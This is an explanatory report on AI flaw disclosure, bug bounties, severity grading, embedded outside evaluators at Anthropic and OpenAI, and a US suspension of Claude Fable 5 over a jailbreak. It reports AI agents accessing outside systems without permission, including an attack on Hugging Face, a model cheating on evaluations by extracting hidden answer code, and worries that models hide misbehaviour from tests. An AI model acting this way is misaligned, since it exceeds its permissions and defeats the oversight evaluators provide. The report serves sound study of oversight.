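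Google's security programmes also let researchers publish the flaws they find. Researchers must give the company reasonable notice to be paid, but *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up Google's approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI reward programme, so this freedom is of little use to people who find them.

### Who decides how serious a flaw is

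The owner's severity grade helps determine how soon an engineer works on a report and how much the finder earns. In its biological programme, Anthropic uses an internal grading scheme and keeps sole discretion over the decision. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, other owners also grade reports against unpublished criteria, and a flaw that one company ranks as severe may matter little to another. They argue that owners are inclined to grade too low because owners like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. FAR.AI has contacts at many of these companies, but in Gleave's experience the companies listen, dispute the severity, set their own timetable and guarantee nothing.

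Outsiders can't easily tell how often owners grade a report too low, because both the criteria and the reports are usually private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want owners to publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them. A finder could then appeal to an independent expert. A company would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and would have to count the case in published statistics.

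In 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, a shared scale for one kind of flaw. It worked on the framework, which has four criteria, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

| Criterion | What the grader assesses | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Highest if it produces expert-level work with severe consequences |
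| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one software vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | Highest if it is public, zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

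The grader adds the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became known in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would get level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly exclude harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible.

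A grader may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which removes one way to understate a flaw. But the owner can still score the four criteria low, and Anthropic itself reviews the reports it receives.

Under the draft, one reason to raise a level is that the owner has no near-term fix. OpenAI cited the same difficulty as a reason to exclude model flaws from its bounty. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for the public, which stays exposed for longer when a flaw is hard to fix.

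A jailbreak gets a lower discoverability score if its finder reports it privately than if they post it online. The difference accurately reflects today's danger, but if owners used the level to decide what to repair first, finders who report privately would wait longer for a fix. The framework also covers only hacking, so a scale for the clinic's flaw would need other criteria, such as how many patients ask about the medicine and how much harm the wrong dose does.

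### Deadlines and publication

Of the 48 policies that mention AI flaws, 65% give a concrete timeline for responding, compared with 31% of policies that don't mention them. The timelines vary widely, and some companies promise only to reply as soon as possible. An owner can also reply within a week and acknowledge the flaw without saying when it will be fixed.

Finders who haven't signed an NDA can set their own publication date. Software finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed period, often a few months. The studies of software patches suggest that the prospect of publication gives companies a reason to fix flaws sooner.

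Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that sets different rules for different flaws. It tells the owner first about security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards. It generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait because the owner is making a real effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other companies whose models could have the same weakness. Even when it publishes, it may withhold dangerous details, and an NDA signed in exchange for deeper access can override the whole policy.

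For flaws in a model's ordinary behaviour, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the owner any notice. It considers whether a specific repair exists, whether the owner is likely to make it in time, and whether publication would help customers choose safer products without helping criminals.

The clinic's wrong dose would probably fall under these looser rules. The case for publishing it quickly is strong, because nobody could use the news to harm a patient and other clinics could add the right dose to their own filters the same day. At 200 bad answers a month, waiting 60 days would mean about 400 more in this clinic alone. Giving the owner a week or two of notice would still be sensible, because the owner might find that the clinic's own instructions caused the error. The clinic should also check whether its contract with the owner restricts what it may publish.

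Anthropic will give software vendors 30 days instead of 90 to deal with serious flaws that Claude finds in their products, starting with reports made in January 2027, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. The policy doesn't cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Retraining a model can take longer than patching a program, so a 30-day deadline might be unfair for some of those repairs, but Anthropic could often add a filter in that time.

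### Reports that get no answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated response. The company's bounty programme excluded problems with its models and directed them to a safety email address, which Barton-Cooper used. The report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a highly destructive chemical weapon.

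This is one case, told by the person who sent the report. xAI may have read the message and fixed the flaw without replying. But someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed it or never read the email, so they can't judge whether it is safe to publish or whether to warn somebody else.

Owners do have a practical reason to reply slowly. In October 2026, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 after a surge of automated reports, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google's AI reward programme stayed open. If an owner receives 1,000 reports a month, 5% of them are valid, and each takes half an hour to check, its staff spend 500 hours finding 50 real flaws, or ten hours per flaw. AI makes false reports easy to write, so the clinic's careful count of wrong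 doses also helps show that a person has checked the problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that owners also leave reports unacknowledged because written records carry legal risk. That incentive is probably weaker for these reports than for an engineer's internal note. The finder keeps a dated copy, and an owner that ignored a clear warning could look worse in court than one that answered it.

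### Protection for people who test models

Some people never report a flaw because they fear being punished for looking for it. Terms of service often forbid attempts to produce harmful answers, and Longpre and Appel note that bans on reverse engineering or automated data collection can also deter research. A safe harbour is an owner's promise not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith. Longpre and Appel want owners to take legal action only if there is evidence that a researcher broke the published rules for testing.

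Many owners have made some promise of this kind. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18% of those that don't. But the clause may not protect the people who need it most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that if a policy excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who tests for them may not be covered. The clinic has less to worry about, since asking its own assistant about doses is ordinary use.

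Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten US state bills on frontier AI, four of which have become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills place duties on large developers and none on researchers, but they give no safe harbour to people who use a frontier model for authorised security tests. The review covers the use of models to test other systems, so it leaves open how the laws affect people who test the model itself.

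Transluce may publish a flaw without first notifying the company if the company offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives owners that want time to prepare a repair a reason to offer safe harbour.

### One report for every affected owner

Several companies' models may give the same wrong dose because they learned from similar text. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a person who finds a flaw could spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers spare finders this work by sharing the reports they receive with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum arranged an agreement for its members to share such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking them to publish how much they use it.

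The proposals of March 2025 included a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company it concerns and set how long to wait before publication. FLARE-AI, released in mid-2026, does part of this job. Someone reporting a flaw first answers whether it has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which of up to 30 further fields appear. The software then produces a report that other programs can read and suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should get it. By default it stores nothing, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

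When FLARE-AI launched, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that could send reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. To reach any other organisation, the finder has to download the report and send it themselves. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a link to the platform that CERT/CC uses for software flaws. CERT/CC specialists review a report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The university said some of the link's benefits, such as checking a flaw across many companies' products, would come later.

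Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more powerful clearinghouse. It would take reports year-round, grade them on a common scale and notify all affected companies and governments at once, under an embargo that allows reasonable time for repair. It would then help finders publish and pay them from a fund supplied by the companies. It would also publish each model's repair times so that customers could compare them before signing a contract. This is still only a proposal, and its funding could be a weakness because the graders would depend on the companies whose flaws they grade.

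None of these measures requires an owner to fix a flaw. A safe harbour restricts what the owner may do to the finder, and the severity framework does not require repairs or set deadlines. Owners choose whether to receive reports from FLARE-AI, which its developers describe as a tool for coordination rather than legal compliance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that a clearinghouse could provide the basis for mandatory repair times, but somebody with authority over the owners would still have to impose them. Until then, an owner could accept the clinic's report, agree that the wrong dose is dangerous and leave the error in the model without breaking any of these arrangements.

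## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An owner can ignore an outsider's report, but it may be harder to ignore an evaluator who works in its own offices. Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have nearly the same access to the owner's systems as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees directly. Such an evaluator could search the training data for the clinic's wrong dose, ask engineers what they had already tried, and test a repaired model before its release. But this helps the clinic only if the evaluator can also get the owner to make the repair.

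### Incidents that release tests could not catch

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic accessed outside systems without permission. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the attack shook the AI field and drew public attention to the risk of catastrophe. From late August, more cases of agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two.

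Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. It points out that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although the company might have used the model internally long before. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and an evaluator can't learn about those by questioning the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

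Apollo Research has a stake in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its point about timing still holds, because an evaluator who first sees a model after an incident is too late to prevent it.

### The September promises

In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September with a similar pledge of "employee-like access". The companies also made a vaguer promise, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presented its new programme in November as meeting the vaguer Accord promise and did not mention Altman's pledge.

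The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published its conditions in an open letter on 18 September. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the main demands:

- Evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
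- They can go directly to the board and the company's other governing bodies.
- They are free to publish their results.
- The company may not pressure them or retaliate against them.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different views and specialities.

None of these demands would require a company to act on a finding. Access to the board comes closest, because directors can overrule managers who decide not to fix a flaw.

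GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper by Charnock and seven co-authors, goes further by recommending continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising concerns with more senior people. It also argues that embedding can make deeper access safer, because evaluators work under the company's security controls. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

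### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls "embedded assessors". Each assessor has its own subject and access.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can use |
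|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, saved copies from training, training data, test results and monitoring records, according to OpenAI's announcement |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Models' internals, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Saved copies from that run, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
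| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their full written reasoning, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores for its attempts.)

The next table compares the two companies' arrangements. The terms for METR at Anthropic come mainly from the company's statements quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The terms at OpenAI come from NPR, Apollo Research's statements and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which is the fullest account of any of the agreements.

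| Term | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI must approve each person from Transluce |
| Time | Access began by 15 October 2026 | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | Differs by evaluator; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
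| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
| Costs | Anthropic supplies laptops and offices | OpenAI supplies computing to Apollo Research and Transluce; Transluce accepts no payment |
| Power to block publication | No veto | Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
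| Power to redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Confidential information at Apollo Research; intellectual property and other non-public information at Transluce |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they are justified | Both may explain how redactions affect their conclusions |
| Duty to act on findings | None reported | None reported |

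METR's terms are better on paper than Transluce's, especially for redaction. Most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the redaction right Transluce accepted could cover nearly all its evidence. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It regards the pilot as a first step and intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, though the two sides have not settled the details.

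Six weeks is longer than outside evaluators often get, but well short of the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends. An evaluator who leaves in mid-January cannot check a fix that OpenAI makes in March.

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI programme because the company started it voluntarily and its partners are credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the programme as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that the company's researchers use. Both can be right, since an evaluator may see very sensitive material about a very small part of the company.

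Financial dependence on an AI company could make an evaluator more cautious than any contract would. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier to walk away from a bad agreement, though AI companies also give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more ambiguous. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, but an evaluator without equity can still depend on that company as a large client.

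### What employees may tell an evaluator

Employees can explain what a company's documents leave out about a flaw. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx said that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

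Under a second rule, Apollo Research can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the evaluators that a team has known about a flaw for three months but never wrote it down. The evaluators would have no document to cite, so they might be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. The rule is reasonable because a single employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it works worst for flaws that nobody recorded, and an owner that fears lawsuits already has a reason to keep few records of flaws.

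OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers deny it. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, even in a conversation the company has approved. The conditions in the open letter protect evaluators from retaliation, but evaluators who depend on what employees tell them need those employees to be protected too.

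### The dispute over Apollo Research's scope

Less than a month after OpenAI announced the programme, Apollo Research publicly complained about its access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during talks. Faisal (2026) reports both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* and says the talks were continuing as of 5 December.

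The scope matters because OpenAI had given Apollo Research four claims to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not lead models to attempt it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Records from one part of one model's training could help assess the first claim for that model. They would be almost no help with the third, because assessing it requires records of how OpenAI's staff and agents use models every day. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims and narrower than OpenAI had announced.

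OpenAI may have meant to start with limited access and add the rest later, which would fit Chen's phrase "initial access" and the two stages in the company's announcement. But the access listed for the first stage was already wider than what Meinke describes. It included unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Nobody outside the talks can tell which account is closer to what OpenAI offered.

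EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo Research had already said the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo took part anyway, as an evaluator might reasonably do to gain initial access. But the dispute shows that once the evaluators had accepted an agreement that let OpenAI control access, they could only complain, publish the limits or leave.

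The evaluators could at least complain in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI widens the access, that right will have made a difference. So far, the dispute is about what the evaluators may look at, and they have not yet published a finding that OpenAI could act on.

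### What METR got changed at Anthropic

METR's reviews provide better evidence of what outsiders achieve, because METR has published what it asked for and what it expected to get. Its most detailed account covers a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D).

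Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five did not initially choose the lowest option, "unlikely" (below a 50% chance). Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

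METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this summary inaccurate. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR also noticed that Anthropic's report had dropped the word "modest", which made the survey look slightly more reassuring than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and removed them from an updated version of its review.

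The larger criticisms stayed in the updated review. The survey's lowest option ran from 0% to 50%, so the results would look the same whether everybody believed the chance was 40% or zero. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously without fully automating it.

| 2026 | What happened |
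|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shared non-public material, and the official review began |
| 25 March | METR sent a draft list of disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sent a draft review |
| 27 April | METR sent an original review and one that assumed the expected corrections |
| 8 May | METR published both |

Nine weeks of work therefore led to two expected corrections in the wording of a report. METR did not ask for a change to the model because it agreed that the risk was very low. It reached that view largely from its own tests and from months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a risky field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, which shows what Anthropic had written before any corrections.

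Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to drop the general veto, and by October Anthropic had given it up for the embedded team. This may be the most useful change to come out of METR's reviews so far, although the September pledges also pushed in that direction and the sources don't separate the two influences.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol

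METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, working from outside the company under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

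The approved post included unflattering results from METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon |
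|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI let METR publish them and report the cheating, so it did not use its right of approval to suppress an embarrassing result in this case. Outsiders can't tell from one approved post how a company would treat a more damaging one.

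METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour in its own models and shared the incidents. It also warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to avoid detection, as could have happened with Google's misplaced penalty. METR thinks testing a model before release cannot settle whether it has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to internal systems. For safety fixes, the best argument for embedding evaluators is that they can follow a model through training, which gives them a chance of telling a repaired flaw from a hidden one.

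### A threshold only the company can declare

By the autumn METR had much deeper access at Anthropic, and its findings concerned a more consequential question. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the speed of AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

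In August Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, which could read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

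In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR could still share its main conclusions and list important evidence it was unable to discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, so the assessment did not test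 the narrower redaction categories announced in October.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR could publish its disagreement, but the threshold is part of Anthropic's policy, and METR's opinion does not trigger anything under that policy.

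In early December, Anthropic delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, EconoTimes reports. METR's assessment came first and may have contributed. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the order of events is only weak evidence that the evaluators caused the delay.

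### From a finding to a repair

An embedded evaluator would need some luck to discover the cause of the clinic's wrong dose, because the evaluators at OpenAI are studying deception, misbehaviour in training and similar risks, not wrong numbers in medical texts. If one did discover it, there are several ways the finding could reach people with the power to act under Transluce's terms.

Transluce could report the finding to its contact at OpenAI, who could pass it to the engineers. If nothing happened, Transluce could raise the matter with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This is an advantage over a clinic that sends a form to an inbox. But the formal dispute procedure covers access, redactions and other conditions of the pilot, and sets no deadline for OpenAI to fix a flaw or even reply.

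Transluce could also publish its findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication, similar to coordinated disclosure. But Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so OpenAI faces no publication deadline for fixing models still in development. Apollo Research's argument about the Hugging Face incident concerned those models.

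Goodfire may be the evaluator that can get flaws fixed most directly. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, the evaluator least like an independent auditor may get the most flaws fixed. It helps engineers fix what they already want to fix, but it would be a poor choice for a flaw that OpenAI preferred to leave alone.

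There are good reasons not to let evaluators order repairs themselves. An evaluator would not have to answer to users if a repair made the model worse for them. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, whoever checks them. Evaluators are also vulnerable to attack. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

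A duty to respond would be a much smaller step than a power to order changes. It could require an owner to state in writing, within 30 days, whether it accepts a finding, what it will change and when the evaluator can test the result. The owner could still refuse, but the board and, after redaction, the public would see the refusal. METR's review of the February report came close to this. It included an itemised list of disagreements, and an updated version showed which ones Anthropic was expected to resolve.

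Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR's six evaluators have laptops and desks inside the company. But bank examiners report to a regulator that can order the bank to change, while the evaluators report to METR, a non-profit that can publish its opinion.

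## When a government orders a correction

Unlike METR, a government can force an owner to act. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a frontier model for the first time, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Less than five hours later, nobody could use it. The model came back after 18 days with a new safeguard. In January 2026, several governments had tried with less success to stop xAI's Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. The EU's AI Act contains a slower procedure.

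### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past those safeguards. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

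Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says the finding then reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

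| 2026 (US Eastern Time) | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Jassy told the White House and the Treasury about the jailbreak | Amazon |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received an order requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model | Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models went offline for all users | Anthropic, to comply |
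| 26 June | Approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 again | Lutnick |
| 30 June | The licence requirement ended for both models | Lutnick |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new classifier | Anthropic |

The order told Anthropic to switch the models off only for foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those living in the US and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply that evening only by suspending access for everyone. The order didn't specify a fix, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

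### What each side says happened on 12 June

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

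David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix a problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief, relaying an account in Politico, describes three calls in which Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to taking the model down.

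These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model while still being willing to repair it. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to deliver the new classifier and get the controls lifted. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, withdrawing the model was in practice the only way to meet a demand to fix or withdraw it.

Officials also gave several reasons for the order. They said the jailbreak gave users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

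The jailbreak was the only problem Anthropic could fix. A classifier cannot strengthen a government's networks, and an order aimed at foreigners would not have stopped Americans who knew the jailbreak from using it. A company that receives such an order has to guess which change would get the order lifted.

### How strong the evidence was

Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that the company tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Under Anthropic's later severity framework, such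 a jailbreak would receive the lowest grade.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models and the task, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

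The government's evidence is harder to assess. Officials on the calls cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings as "proof", according to The AI Daily Brief. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI later praised Fable 5's original safeguards.

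There is still a case for acting on thin evidence. Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and outsiders got past those safeguards within three days. If a government waits for proof of a universal jailbreak, that proof may come from an attack. Some Democrats agreed, including Senator Mark Kelly, who called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". The argument supports a short pause while experts examine the report more strongly than it supports two weeks of restrictions after they had seen it.

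### The new classifier

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company sorts jailbreaks by how far they get past the margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks something inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

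Anthropic calls Amazon's technique minor and says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June. Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says the answers that still get through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker who knows about the classifier will try something else.

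The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. If programmers sent Fable 5 a million harmless requests a day and the classifier blocked an extra one in every hundred, it would refuse 10,000 more requests a day to stop a technique that few people may ever have used. Users had already complained about refusals before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

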